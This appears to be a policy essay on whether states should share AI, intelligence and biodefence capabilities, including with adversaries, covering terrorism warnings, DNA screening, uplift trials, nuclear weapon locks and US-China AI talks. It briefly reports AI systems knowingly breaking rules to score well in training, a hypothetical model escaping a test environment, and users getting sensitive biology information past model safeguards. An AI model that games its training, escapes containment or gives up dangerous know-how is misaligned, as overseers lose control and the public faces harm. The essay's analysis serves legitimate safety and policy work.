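South Korea did far better during the Korean War. The North's invasion gave South Korea's president an urgent reason to want a good army. The United States also took command of South Korean forces and controlled their budgets through its advisers. By January 1953 South Korean units held 59% of the front line. Few governments today would give a foreign AI supplier that much control. *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (Biddle, Macdonald and Baker, 2018) concludes that even modest gains require intrusive and conditional aid, which the United States rarely provides.

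The more seriously a recipient takes a donor's threat to withdraw help, the less it trusts the donor to stand by it in a crisis. If the donor reassures the recipient, the threat becomes weaker. A recipient with another supplier can worry less about both the threat and the donor's reliability. Biddle notes that Iraq could turn to Iran.

Biddle describes rulers who wasted military training because a competent army might overthrow them. Surveillance AI may reverse part of this problem, since such rulers would not have that reason to waste software that identifies disloyal officers. They could use the donor's tools skilfully and every day, but against people other than terrorists.

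Individuals can change sides too. London recalls that Gulmurod Khalimov led a special police branch in Tajikistan and trained in Russia and the United States before commanding Mosul for the Islamic State. A supplier can close a former officer's account on a hosted system, but it can't erase what the officer has learned about how the police search for suspects.

### Giving warnings instead of tools

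A supplier can avoid many of these risks by keeping the tools and sharing only the intelligence they produce. American intelligence agencies already pass on some threat information under a rule called the "duty to warn". If they have credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping, they must warn the intended victim or whoever protects that person, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons*. They may withhold a warning if it would unduly endanger their staff, sources or operations, or a partner's sources. The duty covers adversaries as well as allies, as reported in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *‘Duty to warn’ guided US advance warning of the Moscow attack* (2024).

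Before two suicide bombers killed at least 95 people at a memorial ceremony in Kerman on 3 January 2024, the United States privately warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing an attack. American officials said the warning was specific and early enough for Iran to have prevented the attack, according to Iran International. Iran denied receiving a warning, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Iran ignored the warning or failed to act on it in time.

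More is publicly known about the warning to Russia. The Washington Post reported that on 6 March 2024 the United States told Russian officials that Islamic State was planning an attack and named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. The next day the American embassy advised Americans to avoid concerts and other large gatherings for 48 hours. Gunmen attacked the hall on 22 March and killed more than 140 people.

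Russia took some action on the warning. One American official said that the warning also mentioned a synagogue, and the day after receiving it Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a synagogue in Moscow. A 15-year-old who worked in the concert hall's cloakroom said that managers had told staff what to do in an attack, and that security had been stricter, with trained dogs. Some American officials think the Russians relaxed when nothing happened in the following days.

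Distrust probably mattered as well. Three days before the attack, Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail" meant to frighten Russians. London believes Putin suspected a trap because the warning gave little detail or time to act. Putin had also told the FSB that its most important work was in Ukraine. But Russia had sources besides Washington. Its own security services had acknowledged the ISIS-K threat in the days before the attack, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024), and Iran reportedly warned Moscow too.

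The two governments still disagree about how useful the American warning was. The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service called it "too general" to prevent the attack, while the American ambassador called it "concrete, timely, and credible". Such disputes are hard to avoid when the source is secret, because more detail would help the recipient stop the attack but might also reveal how the sender learned of the plot.

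Other warnings have worked. Putin thanked the United States for information that helped stop attacks in St Petersburg in 2017 and 2019. In January 2025, American intelligence helped Syria's new government stop a bomb attack on a Shiite shrine near Damascus, according to the Daily Herald's *U.S. shared secret intelligence with Syria’s new leaders*. HTS, the group leading that government, had been fighting the Islamic State for years, so it had its own reason to act. Most of these accounts come from American officials, and nobody has published a full count of the warnings sent, so the success rate is unknown.

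AI could help a supplier find more plots to warn about, but it could also produce more false alarms. If most warnings prove false, a suspicious government will have an excuse to ignore the accurate ones. The supplier's analysts therefore need to check the software's results before passing them on, even though checking leaves the recipient less time to respond.

The content of a warning also affects how a recipient can abuse it. If the United States names a concert hall, Russia can post guards there, but if it names a person, the FSB can arrest and interrogate someone the system may have flagged by mistake. Sharing a name sometimes stops an attack, but the supplier should have much stronger evidence before naming a person than before naming a place.

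## Is biodefence safer to share than other capabilities?

Biodefence means guarding people, animals and crops against dangerous diseases, whether these arise naturally, by accident or in an attack. Outbreak warnings are harder to abuse than warnings about terrorists, because they rarely name anyone to arrest. They also protect the country that sends them, since a disease that starts in a hostile country can spread abroad by plane. If infections double every ten days, a rival that finds an outbreak 30 days sooner has one-eighth as many cases to trace, so fewer infected people will have travelled abroad.

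Enemies have cooperated on this basis before. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine while secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. The campaign was still well worth joining, but the donations were poor evidence of Soviet intentions.

### Four capabilities to share

Laboratories can detect outbreaks by sequencing (reading) the genetic material in samples from patients, sewage or aircraft. AI can sort the fragments, pick out unusual ones and estimate which variants will spread. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used models trained on proteins to predict which forms of the COVID-19 virus would spread or escape immunity. The recipient also needs sequencing machines, chemicals, technicians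 and couriers, and a government willing to report outbreaks. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, which gave other governments a reason not to report new variants.

A supplier can share software that detects outbreaks more freely than the weights of a model that predicts how a virus will mutate. Knowing that an outbreak has begun doesn't help anyone make a pathogen, but predicting how a virus will escape immunity could. Withholding training data may not remove this risk once the weights are shared. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, and its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers then retrained it on such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to recognise immune-evading variants.

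Another capability is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. Older software mostly looks for similarity to known threats, so it may miss a sequence that works the same way but looks different. AI can help software judge what a sequence does. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building such a system, is testing OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. But AI can also help people evade screening. Chan and colleagues report a benchmark on which every AI agent tested beat the median expert at designing DNA that does this.

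To use screening, a recipient needs little more than DNA companies that run it, staff to check suspicious customers and, ideally, a law that requires both. Wide sharing also improves screening more than it improves most defences, because a would-be attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and that supplier could be in a rival country. The main danger is that someone with a private copy of the screening tool could test designs on it until one passed. Hosted access reduces that danger because the host can see repeated attempts, but DNA companies may not want to send customers' orders abroad.

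AI can also help design vaccines and drugs. Researchers have used it to produce more stable versions of a bird flu protein, which can help vaccine development. OpenAI has given GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund that wants to make vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a new threat. A country that receives only the model still needs animal studies, clinical trials, regulators and factories.

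Developing vaccines and drugs is the part of biodefence that overlaps most with making weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers altered a drug-discovery model trained to avoid toxicity so that it favoured toxic molecules, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate poisons. Sending countries finished vaccines, rather than the ability to develop them, avoids this problem. But countries that waited for COVID-19 vaccines while richer ones bought the early supply have good reason to want to make their own.

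Tracing a pathogen's origin could deter attackers who hope to stay anonymous. AI can compare genomes quickly and look for signs of engineering, but investigators also need early samples, patient records and reference collections, which a better model can't replace. Genetic evidence helped the FBI link the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 to a flask in a US Army laboratory. The investigation took almost seven years, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later concluded that the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. World Health Organization advisers studying the origin of COVID-19 said in 2025 that China still hadn't supplied data they needed. The overlap with weapons work is moderate, since someone who knows how investigators trace a pathogen might hide its source or frame another country.

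| Rank | Capability | Overlap with weapons work | Best form to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detecting outbreaks | Low | Software, machines and training, offered to almost everyone |
| 2 | Screening DNA orders | Low, unless someone uses the tool to test designs | Hosted access for DNA companies everywhere |
| 3 | Tracing origins | Moderate | Joint investigations and shared findings |
| 4 | Designing vaccines and drugs | High | Finished products, with hosted access for vetted teams |

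Some biodefence capabilities are among the safest a state can share, but design tools are among the most dangerous. Detection is the best to share because it works against natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and a hostile recipient can do little harm with it. Screening is a close second because, although it covers only one route to a weapon, each country that adopts it makes other countries safer too. Tracing ranks lower because its value depends on other governments believing the result. Design tools may save the most lives, but they rank last because a hostile recipient could use them to develop weapons, and the giver can often send the vaccine instead.

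### Does AI help people make dangerous pathogens?

The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the research organisation Active Site. The trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

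So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Some results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members grew cells, compared with 55% of the other group. A combined analysis estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

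AI helped novices far more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. About 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

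Together, the two trials suggest that AI supplied knowledge much more readily than hands-on laboratory skill. But both used models from around mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that researchers overrate the difficulty of the hands-on work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold improvement.

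Novices are the wrong people to study when deciding whether to share with states, because a government can hire biologists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Active Site trial, argues that help for experts matters more and will become dangerous sooner. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain proportionally less because states are already highly capable, but think even a small gain could matter more in absolute terms to a team with good laboratories and private data.

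Evidence on experts is thinner and comes mostly from developers. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, and none of the plans was fully viable. Experts who later tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for biology, which according to Anthropic means that it saved them time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it the equal of a world-leading specialist. But when Anthropic released the previous model, Mythos 5, it had already judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. No published trial of comparable quality has followed trained biologists using AI in a real laboratory, though a supplier would learn most about a state recipient from such a trial.

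A defensive exercise gives the best reason to share these models anyway. Anthropic asked five teams, each made up of a biologist and an AI specialist, to spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three did not. Graders could not reliably tell which teams had a plant-disease specialist, although those teams scored slightly higher and caught a problem that the model had missed. Five teams are too few to prove much, but a small country with general biologists and no plant-disease institute could plausibly gain a lot from these models, and a weapons programme short of specialists might gain in the same way.

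Developers have also begun to measure the extra risk from releasing one more model. The American company Reflection compared its new model with an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet alone. Novices used one of the two models to plan the reconstruction of a virus, but did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the trial was small and its results were not statistically significant. The comparison is still sensible, because refusing to share a model withholds only what the recipient can't get elsewhere, which in biology may be little. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the leading specialised tools that one survey classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. General models also make those tools easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly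 do some biological design work themselves and let experts test many more designs.

### Vetting biologists

Developers handle this risk mainly by restricting public access and making exceptions for people they have checked. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August 2026 cut blocked requests by about 85%, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals looser limits. Anthropic is also working with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants when it published *Expanding support for scientists*.

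In April 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified American companies. On 29 May (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*), it extended access to selected US agencies and allied governments, and to outside developers of defensive tools. Since September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply. They must do research with a clear public benefit, have rules against misuse and limit the model to approved users on secure systems (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*). A separate tier lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for biology (OpenAI, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

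Such checks should stop a lone impostor more easily than a government. The Soviet weapons programme hid much of its work inside Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that also made real medicines. A similar institute today could present genuine vaccine research, a safety committee and secure computers. Its logged questions might eventually look suspicious, but many suspicious questions have an innocent explanation, as in the live-vaccine example.

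The access programmes also put allies first, although the giver has the most to gain from sharing biodefence with countries where disease surveillance is weakest. An adversary's public health agency probably shouldn't get a model that designs proteins, but giving it software that detects unfamiliar viruses in sewage would be safe and would benefit the giver.

### Two duties in the Biological Weapons Convention

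Treaties commit states both to share biological technology and to withhold it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire them, while Article X commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar commitment on civilian nuclear technology.

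The two articles are hard to reconcile because peaceful and military biology use many of the same tools, and the ban depends on purpose. Members may keep dangerous organisms for protective or other peaceful reasons, in quantities that those reasons justify. If Iran asked for an AI model to improve its vaccines, a supplier that agreed might later find that it had assisted a weapons programme, but refusing might deny a legitimate request. The treaty has no inspectorate to determine whether Iran's purpose was peaceful.

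When in doubt, exporting countries have mostly chosen caution. In 1985 a group of them founded the Australia Group, an informal club, to control ingredients for chemical weapons. In the early 1990s it added controls on pathogens and on equipment such as large fermenters. Iran and other developing countries have long complained that these controls break the promise in Article X. Their complaint has some force, because the club's members decide among themselves what is too dangerous to sell. However, signing the convention is weak evidence that a country will comply, since the Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

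Deciding what to share capability by capability would ease the conflict between Article III and Article X, but not remove it. Outbreak detection, DNA screening and finished vaccines give developing countries much of what Article X promises with little risk under Article III. The two duties conflict most over design models, which a supplier could host and make available for a particular project, expanding access as trust grows.

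### The proposal for AI verification

Members of the convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He hoped the UN would play a constructive part, but did not explain how the system would work.

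AI could plausibly help by comparing what countries declare with scientific papers, purchases, shipping records and satellite images. A laboratory that claims to make animal vaccines but publishes nothing, sells nothing and buys unusual equipment might deserve questions. But secret weapons work is rare, and ordinary laboratories are often secretive. If software wrongly flagged 2% of 10,000 legitimate laboratories, it would produce 200 false accusations. Somebody would have to visit those sites, and although AI can help choose where inspectors go, the convention has no inspectors.

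Other countries would also have reason to distrust a system built by an American company. It would show its operators a great deal about their industries, and Russia or China could dismiss its findings as American intelligence. Members could reduce that suspicion by letting several countries run the same software on the same data, though states would still control much of the data.

Progress since the speech has been slow. The convention's members had already set up a working group on compliance and verification in 2022 and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but the year ended without an agreed way to verify the ban. Verification is still needed, since American intelligence agencies reported in 2026 that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, according to Anthropic's account of their annual threat assessment.

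### How defensive laboratories came to look like weapons sites

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure or dismantle the weapons it left behind. The effort, called Cooperative Threat Reduction, later helped Georgia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and other former Soviet states store pathogens safely and detect outbreaks. Its best-known site is the Lugar Center near Tbilisi, which opened in 2011. The Pentagon says it spent about $200 million supporting 46 laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites in Ukraine.

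In 2018 Russia accused the Lugar Center of secret weapons work. Georgia invited foreign experts to visit, but Russia declined to take part. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made similar claims about laboratories there. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, and only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

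Russia has produced no convincing evidence for these charges, which were useful wartime propaganda. Even so, a suspicious neighbour could misread the laboratories. They held dangerous pathogens because their job was to diagnose dangerous diseases, they stood near Russia's borders, and the Pentagon provided much of their funding. A freezer of anthrax samples looks much the same whatever its owner intends. This is a security dilemma, in which the defensive side may be telling the truth and still cause alarm.

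AI would add to the ambiguity. If an American model analysed every unusual pathogen found in Georgia, Russian officials could say that Washington was collecting material for weapons, and even an honest inspector could not determine the model's purpose from its weights. Health ministries would be better sponsors than defence ministries. The supplier could also publish the detection software's test results and offer Russia the same tool. This would not stop a government that wants to make accusations, but it would give other governments evidence to check, as the visit to the Lugar Center did.

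### Can shared defences keep up with attackers?

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that biology favours the attacker. Cures take a long time to develop, so an engineered disease could spread before one is ready, and many viruses still have no cure. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make a related objection to protecting the world by investing heavily in defensive technology. They think biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against.

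Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of getting the virus's genetic sequence, but it took almost eleven months for any country to authorise a fully tested vaccine. A perfect design model would have saved at most two days. If infections double every ten days, one case becomes about 1,000 in 100 days and, in theory, a billion in 300. Even if developers met CEPI's 100-day target for new vaccines, people would have no vaccine for those 100 days, and vaccinating billions of them would take longer still. An attacker doesn't have to run safety trials or build factories on that scale.

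Attackers face difficulties too. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Researchers have used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, but a weapon would have to infect people, spread between them and survive outside the laboratory. These obstacles are becoming easier to overcome, and a state programme could overcome them sooner than a terrorist group could. A state would also risk a contagious weapon spreading back across its own border.

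Defenders can stop an outbreak without a cure. If each infected person infects two others, preventing just over half of those infections makes the outbreak shrink. Masks, cleaner air, testing and isolation can do this without anyone knowing much about the pathogen. This is far harder for a disease as contagious as measles, where each case might infect 15 others and these measures would have to prevent more than 93% of infections. Early detection helps in both cases because it leaves fewer people to isolate and gives factories more time to make masks and tests.

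The objection is therefore persuasive against sharing design models in the hope that defenders will always stay ahead of attackers. It is a poor reason to withhold detection or screening, since keeping them from a neighbouring country does nothing to hinder an attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly recommends that states spread technologies that favour defence and restrict catastrophic ones that favour attack. But a country can do little with an early alarm if it has no masks, tests or spare hospital beds, so a giver may protect itself better by paying for those than by sending a stronger model.

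## Why would a state help an adversary?

A state may help an adversary prevent accidents because the damage, like an outbreak of disease, can cross hostile borders. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could have started a war that destroyed American cities, so the United States had an interest in how well the Soviet Union controlled its weapons. It has a similar interest today in how well China controls its AI. If a laboratory in Hangzhou lost control of a hacking model, the damage would probably spread beyond Chinese networks.

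A state might also help an adversary in order to reassure it. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless may attack or sabotage the rival's programme while it still can, and better protection might persuade it to wait. This works only if the adversary believes the reassurance, whereas help against accidents can work even if the adversary stays suspicious.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

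Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, gained support after members of Congress toured NATO bases in late 1960 and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

The earliest locks were simple. A thief who tried one code every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours to get through all 10,000 four-digit combinations. Engineers later made the codes longer, added circuits that disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses, and placed the lock so deep inside that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it. An engineer can explain a combination lock without revealing anything about the bomb, but this is much harder when the lock is part of the bomb's wiring.

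Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four American decisions about sharing this kind of technology in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024).

| Possible recipient | Years | Technology | Contact between weapons specialists | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Little | Yes |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Recent and limited | No |
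| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Almost none | No |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Years of joint work | Yes |

Soviet engineers needed only the idea of the locks and could work out the rest themselves. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962.

By the 1990s the locks were far more complex, and explaining them to China might have revealed how American warheads worked. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that scientific exchanges between the United States and China resumed in the early 1970s and soon included nuclear science and civil nuclear safety, with China a latecomer eager to learn. But the weapons laboratories began working together only in the mid-1990s, and stopped a few years later when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American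 warhead designs.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that militants might seize one. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and fencing, but had not shared the locks that prevent unauthorized use of American nuclear weapons.

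The Russian case shows that a state can share complex technology with an adversary. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, and their governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in 1994. By the time the scientists discussed the most sensitive devices, they knew one another and had learned what they could talk about without revealing a design.

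Ding concludes that even a willing state can help with complex devices only if the two sides already trust each other. These devices depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down, such as how to fit a lock that will still work after twenty years beside high explosive. Engineers have to pass on this knowledge in person, and each side fears that the other will learn more than it should.

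Four cases are too few to rule out simpler explanations. Russia in 1994 was weak, short of money and on better terms with Washington than it had been for decades, so American officials had less to fear from helping it. But political relations alone don't explain the other cases well. The United States shared its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union during the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises and withheld them from China in a much calmer decade.

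### How safety help can backfire

American officials worried that giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons would look like approval of them. The United States had sanctioned Pakistan for its nuclear tests, and other governments might have concluded that it would soon help countries it had punished. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids helping countries like Pakistan make nuclear weapons, and lawyers argued about whether providing a lock counted as assistance. This objection is weaker for AI, because no treaty forbids China from building advanced models.

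Better control can also lead to riskier deployment. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that American policymakers feared locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. If a lock halved the danger from each day on alert but Pakistan kept its weapons on alert for three times as many days, the total danger would rise by half. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel out the benefit of better safety in some formal models of an AI race. Similarly, a Chinese general might let a more reliable AI system make a decision that an officer would otherwise have made, and the system could still fail in a crisis.

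The recipient has its own reason to refuse help. Pakistani officials feared that American code locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling their nuclear weapons. NATO members have raised the same concern about Palantir's software, and an adversary has much more reason to worry. The supplier could avoid this problem by sending instructions for the recipient to build the device itself, but that would reveal more about how the device works. Pakistani officials later said that their country had developed its own code locks, so Pakistan may have gained the safety benefit without American locks, though outsiders can't check how good its locks are.

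### Which AI safety research can rivals share?

Losing control of an AI system far more capable than people is the accident that would hurt everyone most. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name this as one of three dangers of a race, along with being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war. They want the United States to improve AI safety on its own and with other countries. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything).

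Rendall and colleagues see early evidence of the danger in investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules set for them when doing so earns a better score in training. But they warn that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, so shared safety methods would need to come with honest reports of what they fail to catch.

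Much safety research also makes AI more useful to its owner. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. The method can make an American company's model polite and honest or a Chinese company's model repeat Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips. Developers can also use tests of a model's hacking skill to train it to hack better.

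Chinese researchers may discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. It therefore prefers less technical subjects, such as incident reporting, "red lines" for dangerous abilities and lessons from running a safety institute. Americans could learn from China on some of these subjects, because all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

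*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, describes four risks of any joint project: it could advance the most dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. The paper assesses four kinds of work against these risks.

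| Joint work | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a country used to train a model | Inspectors learn where a data centre is vulnerable, or a partner plants a flaw in the checking tool | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Each government pushes for rules that suit its own companies | Less difficult |
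| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or software for safety experiments | A rival uses them to build stronger models | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon | The tests reveal secrets about weapons or defences | More difficult |

Protocols score well because they mostly record what both sides already know, and verification does because it can be limited to confirming a particular claim. If China declares that it trained a model with a certain amount of computing power, a suitable tool could check the figure without showing how the model works. The Open Skies Treaty applied this principle by letting countries photograph one another's territory from the air only with certified cameras of limited resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws in them.

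The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent for rivals building such tools together. In 1988 their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether they could check limits on the size of tests. Two years later the governments ratified the treaty containing those limits, which they had signed in 1974. Both sides had seen the instruments work, which probably made it easier to agree on the measurements.

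RAND prefers to avoid technical cooperation with China, whereas Bucknall and colleagues would include research on verification. Their view seems better, at least for tools that measure computing power or identify chips. Governments can't invent such tools during a crisis, and a government won't trust one that only its rival understands. Ding's cases also suggest that engineers should start working together before their governments need a result. RAND itself notes that a lack of earlier contact made it harder to help China and Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise favoured sharing.

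Researchers already know one another better than their governments know each other. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and university researchers may know little about the secret systems that would worry a defence ministry most.

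### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China had held only one official meeting dedicated to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and Xi then agreed to new talks on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' argument that Washington would learn more from the talks about China's progress and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a reason to attend even if the talks produce no agreement, although Beijing can also learn about American AI from them.

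On 20 September in Manhattan, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

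Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the two terms are close in meaning here. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

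In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the governments would discuss how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, and that each could quickly warn the other of serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Neither side promised to slow its AI development, and Bessent said that "our interests will not always coincide," as quoted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

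Incident reporting and pre-release testing are both sensible places to start. Incident reporting is on RAND's list of safer topics, and officials can explain it as easily as McNaughton explained the first locks. Pre-release testing needs more care. American officials could tell China that companies should test whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, but sharing the test questions might reveal which steps are hardest.

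A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The hardest rule to write may be the threshold for sending an alert. If an American model escapes from a test environment and gets onto the internet, China would want to know at once. But China would also learn from the warning that an American company has a model capable of escaping, so Washington would be tempted to wait until it was sure the model had spread. A common definition of an incident, which Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing, would make such delays harder to excuse.

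The recipient also has to answer and believe the message, as American warnings to Moscow about terrorist plots have shown. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A new AI channel could fail in the same way, because angry governments tend to cut contact when they most need it.

Regular work between specialists may help rival states keep a channel open during a dispute, but those ties can also fade. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (NTI, 2026). Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026, which keeps some relationships alive, but without government authority they can't share much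 secret information.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Reassurance has a less encouraging history. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, and within days he suggested that a future president could offer them to the Soviet Union. He returned to the idea for years, including at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share milking machines.

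Gorbachev had reason to doubt that Reagan would share the missile shield. American export controls already denied the Soviet Union technology that was far less sensitive, and the shield did not yet exist. Reagan would leave office in 1989, probably long before anyone could build it, and could not make a successor hand it over. Some of Reagan's advisers opposed sharing it because a country that knows how a shield works can look for ways through it.

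Soviet leaders also feared that the shield could help the United States carry out a surprise attack. For example, a shield that could stop 100 missiles would hardly protect the United States if the Soviet Union fired 1,000 first, because 900 would get through. But if the United States fired first and destroyed 900 of those missiles on the ground, the shield could stop the 100 that remained.

Sharing the shield would not have solved this. If both countries had shields, each would have had more reason to strike first, unless they had already cut their missiles to very low numbers. Reagan wanted deep cuts, and at Reykjavik he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on them. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on confining work on the shield to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused.

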